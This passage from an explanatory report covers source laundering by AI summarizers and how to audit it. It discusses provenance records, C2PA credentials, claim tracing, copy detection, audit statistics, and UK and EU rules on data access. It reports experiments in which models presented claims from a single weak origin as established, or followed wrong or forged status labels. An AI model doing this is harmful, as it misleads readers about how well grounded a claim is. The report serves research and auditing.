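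Developers of AI systems for finance have built similar records. *NumTrace* (2026) describes one for numbers in reports by AI analysts. The record's five fields include the exact place the number came from, any calculation that produced it, and the first stage at which an error shows. In the Norbury case, that last field would record site B, where the post first disappeared from the attribution. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) also gives each claim an owner who must answer for it.

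### Why the status needs its own field

D could instead write "nobody has confirmed this", but models often drop such phrases when they summarize. Jiao and colleagues tested whether a separate label survives better. Each of their 100 cases, like the one about the fictional town of Veramoor, had five pages that all depended on one weak origin. A model read the pages and wrote a briefing. It then answered a question from the briefing alone, as happens when one AI agent passes its notes to another. The table shows how many of the 100 answers presented the claim as established.

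| Model | Weak origins it recognized when asked directly | Laundered, own briefing only | Laundered, own briefing and own label | Laundered, briefing and label by Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognized almost every weak origin, but most of its answers lost that judgement when the next step received only its prose. Attaching GPT-4o's own label cut the number of laundered claims from 76 to 3. With Claude Opus's labels, the four models laundered no claims. They also accepted all 96 claims in a comparison set backed by independent primary records, so they had not become cautious about everything.

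The label worked equally well as a line of structured data and as a fixed English sentence. When the researchers asked for a free-form briefing that explained how well grounded the claim was, the models again laundered none of the weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported ones because the briefings added new doubts. The label apparently protects a claim's status because no later step can reword it.

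A list of hops isn't enough to prevent laundering. GPT-4o-mini laundered 22 of 30 claims when it received the pages with an explicit map of which page cited which, but none when it also received a verdict on the type of source. So the Norbury record needs its last row, even though a careful reader could infer it from the others.

The models followed wrong labels as consistently as correct ones. Jiao and colleagues used a weak labeller that mistook 41 of the 100 weak origins for independent evidence, and the four models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on those labels. Who fills in the status field therefore matters more than who writes the summary. The models in these experiments also passed on only one claim at a time, while a news digest may contain dozens.

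The status also has to come from somewhere that a page's author can't edit. If an answer engine read the status from the article, site B could type "Verification status: confirmed" at the top. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model should attach its sources as structured data that software can check, since a model can also invent a source in its text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) formally makes the point that if a trusted or an untrusted writer could have produced the same text, no reader can tell which one did from the text alone. A tag settles the question if software can verify it with a key that the untrusted writer doesn't have.

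### Signed credentials

The best-developed system of such tags is Content Credentials, an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to the technical specification from C2PA (2026), a credential works as follows:

1. The publisher's software collects statements about the file, such as who made it, with what device and what edits followed. C2PA calls these assertions.
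2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and includes it among the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a data structure and signs that structure with the publisher's private key. C2PA calls the structure a "claim", which has nothing to do with a claim in the news.
4. The reader's software checks the signature, the signer's certificate and the hash.

If D signed its article, the resident could confirm that D had published exactly this text, but she would learn nothing about the water from the signature. C2PA's principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and its trust model is based on the signer's identity. Tech Bullion could have validly signed the paid story about Myanmar's rare earths. Security researchers have also found that the system does not yet meet its own security goals.

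A file's credential can refer to the credentials of the material used to make it, so an edited video can keep the history of its clips. D could in principle list C's article in the same way. But if a reporter reads C's story and types a new one, the software has no imported file to record, and D would have to voluntarily disclose that it relied on C's story.

Support for text is new and still disputed. C2PA began with media such as photographs and video, whose file formats have room for hidden data, and a plain text file has none. In a February announcement, C2PA (2026) said that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, without saying how many of these involve text, and presented plain text documents as an addition in version 2.3. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, which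 already follows version 2.4, offers three methods:

- For plain text, the software turns the credential into invisible characters and adds them at the end.
- For source code and similar files, it puts a marked block in a comment or at the top of the file.
- For web pages, it puts the credential, or a link to it, in the page's header.

The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. They normally select a variant of the visible character before them. In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't allow, but accept that the method is unlikely to disturb searching or display. They suggest that the European Union's AI Act may have added urgency, because it requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. Such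 a mark would show that a machine wrote a page but not where its claims came from.

Encypher, which sells signing services, says the characters survive copy and paste. But they come at the end of the text, so someone who copies only the first two paragraphs leaves them behind. Someone who rewrites the article, or has a model do it, produces new text with no credential. C2PA also allows publishers to keep credentials in a separate repository, where software could look up a text that had lost its own. That works for exact copies and near duplicates but probably not for a reworded story. None of the four Norbury outlets simply reprinted the one before it, so credentials would have identified the four publishers but none of the hops between them.

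### Tracing a claim backwards

Where no record exists, an investigator or a program has to rebuild one in five steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Find earlier versions of each claim.
3. Put the versions in order of time.
4. Work out which version copied which.
5. Name the earliest origin found.

A model can do the first step, but it is bad at reporting where in a document each claim appears. Guan's system therefore ties claims to exact quotations, which ordinary software can find in the document, and drops any claim whose quotation the software can't match. The model also has to replace words such as "it" or "the plant" with full names so that each claim makes sense alone, and it may pick the wrong name.

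When a summary gives no citations, its sentences also have to be matched to the documents the model received. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic matching for intelligence analysts. The matched passages fully supported 58.9 per cent of sentences in summaries of social media posts and news about disasters, and at least 74 per cent in summaries of news agency stories and reports on cyberattacks. The experiments date from 2023 and used GPT-3.5, and the summaries were paraphrases of extracted sentences, which made them easier to match than free summaries. The gap still suggests that messy material like the Norbury post is the hardest to trace.

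Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, formally defined the second step. Their claim provenance graph has a node for each source together with the statement it made, and arrows from earlier statements to the later ones they influenced. Each arrow is labeled by whether the later statement is identical to the earlier one, paraphrases it, follows from it, or was only motivated by it, which includes contradicting it.

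Their example is the false rumour that Facebook would soon charge its users. It goes back to a story on the website National Report, which they say originally claimed that Facebook could cease to exist unless it dealt with its rising costs. A search for "charge" and "fees" might miss that version, which also makes a different claim. In Norbury, the first post might have been a question about brown water that a second user turned into a statement.

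Their program looks for sentences similar to the claim in pages published earlier. It then uses an entailment model to check whether the surrounding text supports a sentence such as "National Report claims that Facebook will charge users". On 535 annotated documents, it found 81 per cent of the sources, and 72 per cent of the sources it named were correct. These figures measure only how well it identifies sources within an article, and newer language models would probably do better.

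Zhang and colleagues then used the graph to judge 495 claims from FactCheck.org. Their verdicts were more accurate when they counted only the sources at the start of the arrows than when they counted every article. They say they have not solved the wider problem, and they leave out sources that influence a writer but are not named in the writer's text. Site B and national outlet D are both sources of this kind.

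The third step relies on dates, which can be wrong. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions the false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. In 2008 Google's software found an undated copy of a 2002 article about the airline's real bankruptcy and treated it as new, and the share price collapsed within minutes. A program that ordered pages by their listed dates would have made the same mistake.

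### Overlapping text and shared mistakes

If one article links to another, the fourth step is easy. When there is no link, similar text is the usual clue. Comparing every pair of articles in full would take too long, so search companies and researchers compare short fingerprints of the text. The best-known fingerprinting method is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997.

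The software first lists every run of a few consecutive words in each text. With runs of three words, "The Norbury water plant is contaminated, reports say" has six, beginning with "the Norbury water". "The Norbury water plant is contaminated, according to site B" has eight. The sentences share four of the ten different runs, so their similarity is 4/10, or 0.4.

MinHash estimates this number without comparing the lists. A hash function turns every run into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their similarity. With 100 different hash functions, about 40 of the smallest numbers would match for these two sentences, give or take about five. The software then stores only 100 numbers per article, whatever the article's length.

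The method finds reprints and lightly edited copies but can miss rewordings. "Tap water in Norbury is unsafe to drink" shares no run with either sentence, so its similarity to both is zero, even if its writer was working from B's story. The filter that Metales and colleagues tested failed on reworded articles for the same reason.

Another test compares facts instead of wording. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 database paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, uses the principle that shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. Two careful reporters will both spell the plant manager's name correctly, but they are unlikely to misspell it in the same way unless one copied the other or both copied someone else.

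In the basic version of their model, ε is the chance that a source gets a detail wrong, *n* is the number of equally likely wrong answers, and *c* is the chance that a copier copies any given detail. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/*n*. If one copies the other, the probability is *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*. The table uses the invented values ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8.

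| What two sources report about one detail | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | × 0.2 |

Suppose the probability that D copied C was 10 per cent before anyone compared the articles. Four shared correct details raise it to only 19 per cent. Adding the one shared misspelt name raises it to 90 per cent.

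The calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. If the manager's name is Smyth, two reporters could easily both write "Smith" independently, so the shared error would be little evidence of copying. The test also requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the full method estimates the true answers and the copying together. On the first day of a rumour nobody knows whether the main claim is true, so only side details such as names, dates and addresses can help. A model that paraphrases an article usually keeps these details, so the test complements MinHash. Neither method shows the direction of copying without dates or other evidence.

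Checking for copying is also slow. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports that, with the techniques then available, this check could make the search for true values 10 to 100 times slower. That rules out comparing everything on the web, but an answer engine that has retrieved ten pages has only 45 pairs to compare.

### Reading the attributions

Many articles include the sources of their information, and a program can extract them. Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles*, had two annotators label the sources in 1,304 articles, sentence by sentence. About half of the sentences had a source. The best system used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on these labels to decide whether a sentence had a source and then name it. It was right for 83 per cent of all sentences, 91 per cent of those based on emails or social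 media posts, and 78 per cent of those based on press reports and other published work.

Tracing Norbury from D to the post involves three press reports and one social media post. If the same accuracies applied to each hop and the errors were unrelated, a program would get the whole route right a little over 40 per cent of the time (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.91). Even that figure is optimistic, because the correct answer for site B's sentence in such a test would be "reports", which doesn't lead to site A.

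Spangher and colleagues also trained models to detect when an article lacks a source it would normally have, and the models succeeded up to 81.5 per cent of the time. A tool like that might flag D's story because the water company isn't in it, which would help to fill in the "checked by" field.

The newest models can identify original sources almost perfectly when the evidence is complete. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models sets of pages that stated which other pages they relied on, and asked for the original ones. GPT-5.5 and o3 named exactly the right pages in all 100 sets with one origin and all 100 with two. Claude Opus got 88 and 100 right, respectively. GPT-4o got only 59 of the single-origin sets right, and GPT-4o-mini got none. The researchers didn't test sets with missing citations. They point out that links, dates and similar wording can each be absent or wrong, so any reconstructed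 route to a claim's origin is an estimate.

A program can also find an earlier page with the same claim and mistake it for the origin. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) measured this kind of error using numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Searching the agents' records for a matching value accepted at least 87 per cent of the numbers that came from the wrong source or had no source. A stricter check certified only 85 of 211 numbers, but 78 of those 85 were traceable. An auditor of the Norbury claim faces the same choice between a loose check and a strict one, since a year-old complaint about the town's water would match the claim without being its source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through AI agents, still lists reliable tracking of information that changes form along the way as an open problem.

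The fifth step can therefore identify only the "earliest origin found". If the author of the Norbury post has deleted it and nobody saved a copy, the trail ends at site A, though its words "according to a post" show that there was an earlier source. If site A is gone too, site B looks like the origin. Searches also miss private groups and networks that block crawlers.

### Labels for outlets

Rating an outlet is much easier than tracing a claim's origin. NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its reliability ratings "now appear" in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. Only subscribers to its browser extension see them, and NewsGuard mentioned no agreement with OpenAI or Google in the announcement.

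NewsGuard's extension shows subscribers a score beside each news source that the chatbot cites. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displayed TASS's score of 15 out of 100. The extension has scores for more than 13,000 sites. Sites are scored before a rumour starts, so the extension can warn readers within seconds about a known propaganda site, which no method of tracing can do. A score doesn't show whether D investigated a story or copied it.

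| Method | What the resident would learn about D's article | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet rating | D is generally reliable | The rating company |
| Signed credential | D published exactly this text | D |
| Claim record | The claim began with an anonymous post and nobody has checked it | Each outlet in the chain |
| Reconstruction | The claim probably began with an anonymous post | The answer engine or an investigator |

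NewsGuard also sells data on individual claims, with more than 60,000 instances of false claims spreading online. This data is more relevant to the resident's problem, but it only covers rumours that an analyst has already examined.

### Protecting the person at the origin

If the anonymous account belongs to a plant worker who saw a bad test result, a full record of the claim could get her fired. The record would contain her account name and the minute she posted, and the saved copy would remain even if she deleted the post. A signed photograph could reveal more. In C2PA's example, a photograph's credential includes details of the camera and the GPS location. C2PA strongly encourages developers to let creators control what a credential includes. It also allows assertions to be removed later, as long as the credential declares the removal.

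The Norbury record could work in a similar way. If an editor at site A had spoken to the worker and seen the test result, the "checked by" field could name the editor, and the first-appearance field could read "account withheld to protect the source". The resident could not judge the post for herself and would have to trust the editor, as she would with an unnamed source in a newspaper.

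## How should an AI summarizer be audited for source laundering?

An auditor who can trace claims back to their origins still has to choose which answers to trace and decide what counts as a loss. An audit for source laundering has six steps:

1. Choose questions about breaking and disputed claims.
2. Put each question to the system, and immediately save the answer and every page it cites.
3. Repeat each question.
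4. Split the answers into atomic claims.
5. Trace each claim to the earliest origin found.
6. Have two people independently code what each answer lost.

### Choosing the questions

Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews with trending queries, which reflect real public interest but are mostly about sport and entertainment. For their audit of Reddit Answers, Goyal and colleagues had a small OpenAI model select posts that asked for advice, support or information and turn each into a short question. The original posts had a median length of 162 words, and Reddit's tool refused about three quarters of them when the researchers submitted them whole. Two people checked 50 of the selected posts. One judged that 84 per cent belonged in the sample, and the other 88 per cent.

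Starting from posts works better for a laundering audit because the auditor knows where the claim began. She could collect unverified local posts each morning and rewrite each as a question, so the one about Norbury becomes "Is Norbury tap water safe?" The rewriting needs care, since a model could easily produce "Why is Norbury's water contaminated?", which assumes the claim is true. People ask both kinds of question, so the audit should include both and report their results separately.

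The list also needs well-sourced claims. A system that called everything unconfirmed would never omit a warning, and the auditor would notice the problem only when it cast doubt on a claim that a laboratory had confirmed. She should finalize the list before the first run so that she can't drop questions after seeing the answers.

Xu and colleagues found about 13 atomic claims in the average Overview, so an auditor needs about 31 answers to collect 400 claims. If the auditor's questions trigger Overviews as often as the study's question-form queries did (64.7 per cent), 48 questions would be enough. At the rate for political queries (7.5 per cent), the auditor would need more than 400 questions.

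### Saving the evidence in time

Saving source pages late can badly distort an audit's results. In Xu and colleagues' audit, forecast pages had often changed before the software read them, and only 48 per cent of claims in the mostly weather-related "Climate" category appeared to have support, compared with 89 per cent overall.

News stories change too. Suppose the chatbot answers at nine, national outlet D adds the water company's denial at noon, and the auditor saves the page that evening. She would wrongly blame the chatbot for omitting the denial. She therefore needs to save a time-stamped copy of each cited page, and any pages it links to, within minutes of the chatbot's answer.

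Xu and colleagues opened a fresh browser for each query, clicked "Show more" to reveal the whole Overview, and kept the text fragments in Google's links, which mark the passage Google apparently meant to cite. They ran all their searches from one location in Northern Virginia, whereas an auditor interested in Norbury would want a connection near the town.

Their software skipped nine social platforms, including Facebook, X and Reddit, because of logins and bot detection. That would be a serious gap in this audit, since the missing pages are the likely origins of the claims. Goyal and colleagues collected 337,690 Reddit threads through the site's official interface. On other platforms, auditors may have to save posts by hand, which is feasible for about a hundred claims.

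Answers vary between runs, so the auditor should ask each question at least three times, and again on later days to see whether a correction has reached the answer. Repeated questions mustn't count as separate evidence. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches but only 32,608 different queries. Correcting for the repetition raised the share of queries with an Overview from 13.7 to 16.0 per cent. They also repeated their main analyses with each search weighted by 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of times the query occurred, so that every query counted equally. An auditor can weight repeated questions the same way.

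### Splitting and coding the claims

A language model can split the answers into claims, but the usual instructions would remove the attributions the auditor needs to check. Xu and colleagues required each extracted claim to come from the answer, state one thing, make sense on its own, and say something about the world rather than about a source. The last requirement turns "According to a post, the plant is contaminated" into "The plant is contaminated". A laundering audit should instead store the attribution, the hedge and the verification status in separate fields beside the claim.

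Extraction also misses facts. Two people checked 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 that the model had extracted, but the model had missed 273 facts, about 17 per cent of the total. If it tends to skip asides such as "the company has not commented", the audit will undercount the warnings that the summaries kept. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers in full.

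In the fifth step, the auditor follows the links, dates, shared wording and shared mistakes back to the earliest origin she can find. She should allow the entry "not traced", because a guess recorded here would later be treated as a finding.

Two people then code each claim without knowing which system wrote the answer, and settle their disagreements afterwards. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

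κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each coder marks 28 of 80 warnings as lost, and they agree on 72 of the 80, or 0.90. They would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.78. Xu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 when judging extracted claims and 0.94 when judging support, but one of the two coders for the extracted claims was the study's lead author and so could not have been neutral.

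Agreement would probably be lower for lost warnings, because people differ about how certain a sentence sounds. The coders need a concrete question, such as "Does the answer include a warning that nobody has confirmed this claim?"

### Three rates

The coding yields three rates. Each divides the number of claims that suffered a loss by the number that could have suffered it.

| Rate | Claims that could suffer the loss | Claims that did |
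|---|---|---|
| Origin loss | Trace back to a social media post | The answer doesn't disclose this |
| Status loss | Have a warning in the cited page, such as "unconfirmed" | The answer omits the warning |
| False confirmation | Have one origin | The answer attributes them to several sources |

These rates come from measures that researchers have used separately, and are not an established standard. Xu and colleagues labeled each claim only for support. The studies of medical summaries counted how often a model kept the original level of certainty, which is close to measuring status loss. *LaunderBench* counted answers that presented a claim as established when it had one weak origin, which overlaps with the other two rates.

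The chatbot's answer about Norbury counts as an origin loss and a false confirmation. It isn't a status loss, because the articles from C and D contained no warning to omit.

To measure false confirmation, an auditor needs a rule for interpreting links. The phrase "several outlets report" clearly implies several sources, but three links after a sentence might mean only that the system found three pages. The auditor can count the two cases separately and calculate the main rate from those with explicit wording.

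### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An auditor extracts 400 claims from a chatbot's answers and traces 120 of them to social media posts. The answers hide that origin for 90 of the 120, so origin loss is 90/120, or 75 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 120) = 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way.

The formula treats the 120 claims as independent, but claims from the same answer tend to get the same audit result. If the 120 claims came from 40 answers with three claims each, and the correlation within an answer was 0.5, the sample would be only as precise as 120 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5) = 60 independent claims. The margin of error would then grow to 11 points.

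Untraced claims add another uncertainty. Suppose 30 further claims could be traced only to a phrase like "reports say". If all 30 began as posts and the answers omitted that, origin loss would be 120/150, or 80 per cent.

It also matters where the origin disappeared. Suppose the cited pages named the post for 50 of the 120 claims, and the chatbot dropped it for 20 of those. For the other 70 claims, the news outlets had already removed the post. The chatbot's own loss rate is 20 of 50, or 40 per cent. Better instructions to the model might reduce that rate, but they couldn't help with the other 70.

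If 80 claims had a warning in the cited page and coders mark 28 as having lost it in the answers, the rate of status loss is 35 per cent. If 200 claims had one origin and the summarizer attributed 50 of them to several sources, the rate of false confirmation is 25 per cent. Readers may care more about what share of the confirmations they see are false. If the summarizer also correctly attributed 30 claims to several independent sources, 50 of the 80 confirmations were false, or about 63 per cent.

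An audit of this size can show that a system has a serious problem, but it is too small to rank similar systems. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between origin losses of 75 and 65 per cent, an auditor needs about 325 claims from social media for each system. If 30 per cent of claims come from social media, as in the example, the auditor needs to sample nearly 1,100 claims per system.

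### Correcting for the coder's mistakes

Two people can code 80 warnings in an afternoon, but an audit with thousands needs software, usually a language model, and its mistakes can change the result substantially. Its sensitivity is the share of lost warnings that it flags as lost, and its specificity is the share of surviving warnings that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of loss is *p*, the coder will flag

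*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

of all the warnings. Solving for *p* gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the 35 per cent in the example came from software with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected rate is (0.35 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27 per cent. The table shows the corresponding numbers of warnings, rounded.

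| | Flagged as lost | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Survived | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Total | 28 | 52 | 80 |

About a third of the flags are mistakes, even though the coder is right most of the time. Most of the warnings survived, so a small error rate among them produces many false flags. With this coder, a system that lost no warnings would still appear to lose 15 per cent.

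The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.75 widens the margin of error from about 10 points to about 14, and the specificity is itself an estimate. If the auditor measured it on 100 surviving warnings, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. That uncertainty alone would give corrected rates from 19 to 33 per cent.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the auditor has people code a sample and compares their verdicts with the software's. The sample should include many warnings that the software did not flag, because that group is the largest. Xu and colleagues checked 20 verdicts for each of their five labels. People confirmed all 60 of the verdicts that counted a claim as unsupported, but found that the software had overstated the support in two of the 40 that counted a claim as supported. If both of those claims had no support, and the same 5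 per cent error rate applied to all the supported claims, about 15 per cent of claims would be unsupported rather than 11. The software may instead have confused direct with looser support in those two cases, and a sample of 40 is too small to settle it.

The software can also be more accurate on some systems than on others. If one chatbot writes "unconfirmed" and another writes "the company has yet to comment", the software might recognize only the first as a warning. An auditor comparing systems should therefore measure the software's errors on each one.

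### The matched test

An audit of real answers can't easily show whether the source made any difference to the model. A claim from a reporter and a claim from an anonymous post usually also differ in topic, wording and number of copies. A matched test keeps all of these the same and changes only the attribution:

- "The Norbury water plant is contaminated, according to a reporter at the Norbury Courier."
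- "The Norbury water plant is contaminated, according to an anonymous post on a social network."

The auditor places each sentence in an otherwise identical set of documents, asks the summarizer the same question about both sets, and repeats this for many claims. Economists use the same design when they send employers identical CVs under different names. The table gives invented results for 100 pairs of document sets.

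| | Post's claim stated as fact | Post's claim qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's claim stated as fact | 65 | 15 |
| Reporter's claim qualified | 5 | 15 |

The model stated the reporter's claim as fact 80 times and the post's claim 70 times. Only the 20 pairs with different outcomes help show whether the attribution mattered. In 15 of them the model stated only the reporter's claim as fact, and in the other 5 only the post's. If the attribution had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the model distinguishes between the sources.

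The difference alone would be a misleading score, though, because the model still stated 70 of the 100 anonymous claims as fact. A model that qualified every claim would show no difference between the sources and launder nothing. The auditor should report both the difference and the number of anonymous claims stated as fact.

The same design can test the other losses. Adding "the water company has not confirmed this" to one version of a document shows whether the warning survives, and adding three rewritten copies shows whether the model starts referring to "several outlets". The claims have to be invented so that the model can't answer from memory. But in *The SMeL Test*, models sometimes treated synthetic documents as possible fiction. This could make both versions seem less believable, so the difference between their results is more reliable than either result alone.

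### Why the test documents should stay private

The documents for these tests should be in a closed set that only the system under test can read. An auditor could instead publish the rumour on the open web and wait for answer engines to find it, which would also test search and ranking, as a closed set can't. Lily Ray's invented Google update and the BBC journalist's claim to be a hot-dog champion showed how quickly a single web page can reach AI answers.

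The main objection to planting a false claim is that it can spread beyond the test. Other websites copied Ray's article, and scientists cited the invented disease bixonimania. A false report about drinking water could do far more harm, since people might buy bottled water they can't afford or jam the water company's phone lines. They would also be subjects of an experiment they hadn't agreed to.

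Once strangers copy the rumour, the auditor also loses control over how many versions exist and how they are worded, so she can't tell which feature the model responded to. Briefly publishing a silly claim about herself would be low-risk, but it wouldn't show much about how a system handles frightening news.

An operator can add the test documents to a private copy of its search index and run its whole system on that copy. Outsiders can build a small search tool over their own documents and connect it to the operator's model. This tests how the model writes, but not how the operator's system chooses pages. To study page selection, outsiders can follow real rumours that other people started.

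Even observational audits have side effects. Xu and colleagues note that their searches used Google's computing power and that their visits to cited pages may have registered as advertising views. They didn't click on advertisements, bypass paywalls or scrape platforms that forbid it.

### What operators can see that outsiders can't

An operator has records of every stage between the question and the answer, while an outsider has the two ends.

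| Stage | Operator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search strings that the system generated | The question |
| Retrieval | Every page fetched, and when | The pages that the answer cites |
| Selection | The passages kept and the passages cut | Nothing |
| Writing | The model's full input, version and settings | The finished answer |
| Reading | How many people saw the answer and clicked | Nothing, unless volunteers share their browsing |

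In the worked example, an outsider knows only that 28 of 80 warnings disappeared. An operator might find that the system cut 20 when it selected passages, and that the model dropped only 8 of the 60 it received. The outsider would probably recommend a better prompt, which could save at most 8 warnings, while the operator would see that the system should keep the sentences around each passage.

Operators also decide what to publish, and have little reason to publish bad results. Xu and colleagues needed considerable engineering work for one 40-day snapshot, and they ask companies to offer interfaces built for auditing or to sign data-sharing agreements with independent researchers. It would be sensible for outsiders to choose the questions and do the coding while the company supplies the logs. Without a voluntary agreement, outsiders depend on the law for access.

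### UK rules on Google's AI search

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed a "publisher conduct requirement" on Google on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists five duties. Google must:

- give publishers effective control over whether its generative AI uses their search content
- explain publicly how its AI uses that content
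- give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features
- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for users to reach it
- explain its approach to attribution publicly

The CMA's decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives Google six months to comply, so most duties were due to take effect on 3 December 2026. Controls for individual pages are due in March 2027.

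The figures go to publishers and cover only their own content. Regional paper C could learn how often its pages appeared in Google's AI features and how many people clicked, but not which other pages supplied the same claim. Researchers get no access to the logs.

The CMA also dropped or rejected several measures that would have helped an auditor. In its draft, the CMA expected Google to publish measurements of how factual its AI answers are. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors, and the CMA removed the expectation, partly because nobody could compare Google's figures with those of rivals that had no such duty. Google still has to explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality. The CMA also removed a reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, because identifying them is technically difficult.

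Several publishers and trade bodies asked for an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided Google's own reports would be enough. Google must report every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is satisfied. The CMA will receive a confidential version with detailed figures and expects Google to publish a summary. It can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns.

The CMA may judge whether attribution has improved by counting how often AI answers include links and how many they include. The chatbot's answer about Norbury would score well because it has two links, but the CMA would learn nothing about the anonymous post from the count.

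If newspapers that do their own reporting use the new controls to opt out and sites that copy them do not, Google's answers will cite more copies. Auditors should therefore record whether a publisher had opted out at the time of each answer.

### European competition cases

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of online content for AI in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, or gives itself privileged access to their content that disadvantages rival AI developers (European Commission, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*).

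The case was still open in autumn 2026. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a questionnaire that the Commission sent to publishers in July to ask whether they would use the opt-out that Google had announced in June and planned to offer worldwide. Their replies could affect the outcome of the case.

Five French publishing organizations added a complaint on 29 October, after Google launched its AI search features in France that July. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the organizations have not published the complaint and that their statement contains no traffic figures. They object that they lack control over content used to create a substitute for visits to their sites. The investigation could end in binding changes or in fines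 of up to 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

None of this gives researchers data. The Commission can collect evidence from Google, but it may never ask how often an Overview hides where a claim came from, because its case concerns fair competition. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports that the EU also ordered Google in July 2026 to share search data, but with its competitors rather than researchers.

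### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the only one of these laws with a route designed for researchers. Article 40 covers very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates when they reach at least 45 million users in the EU. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* lists Google Search and Bing as the designated search engines. AI Overviews appear within Google Search, so researchers could plausibly request data about them, but a separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or the service it belongs to.

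*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. One, under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, is to apply directly to the company for data that is already public, such as a searchable library of posts. This could help with the tracing step, since software often can't read social platforms. The European Commission has enforced the duty to provide public data, and issued its first decision and fine for breaching it against X.

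Articles 40(4) to 40(11) cover data that isn't public. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, give logs of what users saw as an example. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which assesses them and then makes the request to the company on their behalf. Applicants must meet seven conditions:

1. They belong to a research organization.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose their funding.
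4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. The data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate.
6. The research will contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU or to assessing measures against them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

The first condition probably excludes most newsrooms and independent auditors. The fifth favours a narrow request. A university team could ask for the pages retrieved, the passages given to the model and the number of people who saw the answer, for a fixed list of rumours over two weeks. An outside audit would strengthen the application by showing exactly which question public data can't answer, such as whether 20 of the 28 lost warnings disappeared during selection.

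The route has been open since October 2025, and progress was slow at first. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, with AI features among the topics. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had warned of legal, technical and organizational barriers.

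Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, draw lessons for other applicants from their own rejected request. The slow procedure is a particular problem for breaking news, because a request can succeed only if the company still has its logs from the first day of the rumour. Researchers therefore have to save the public answers and pages that day, before they know whether they will see the logs.
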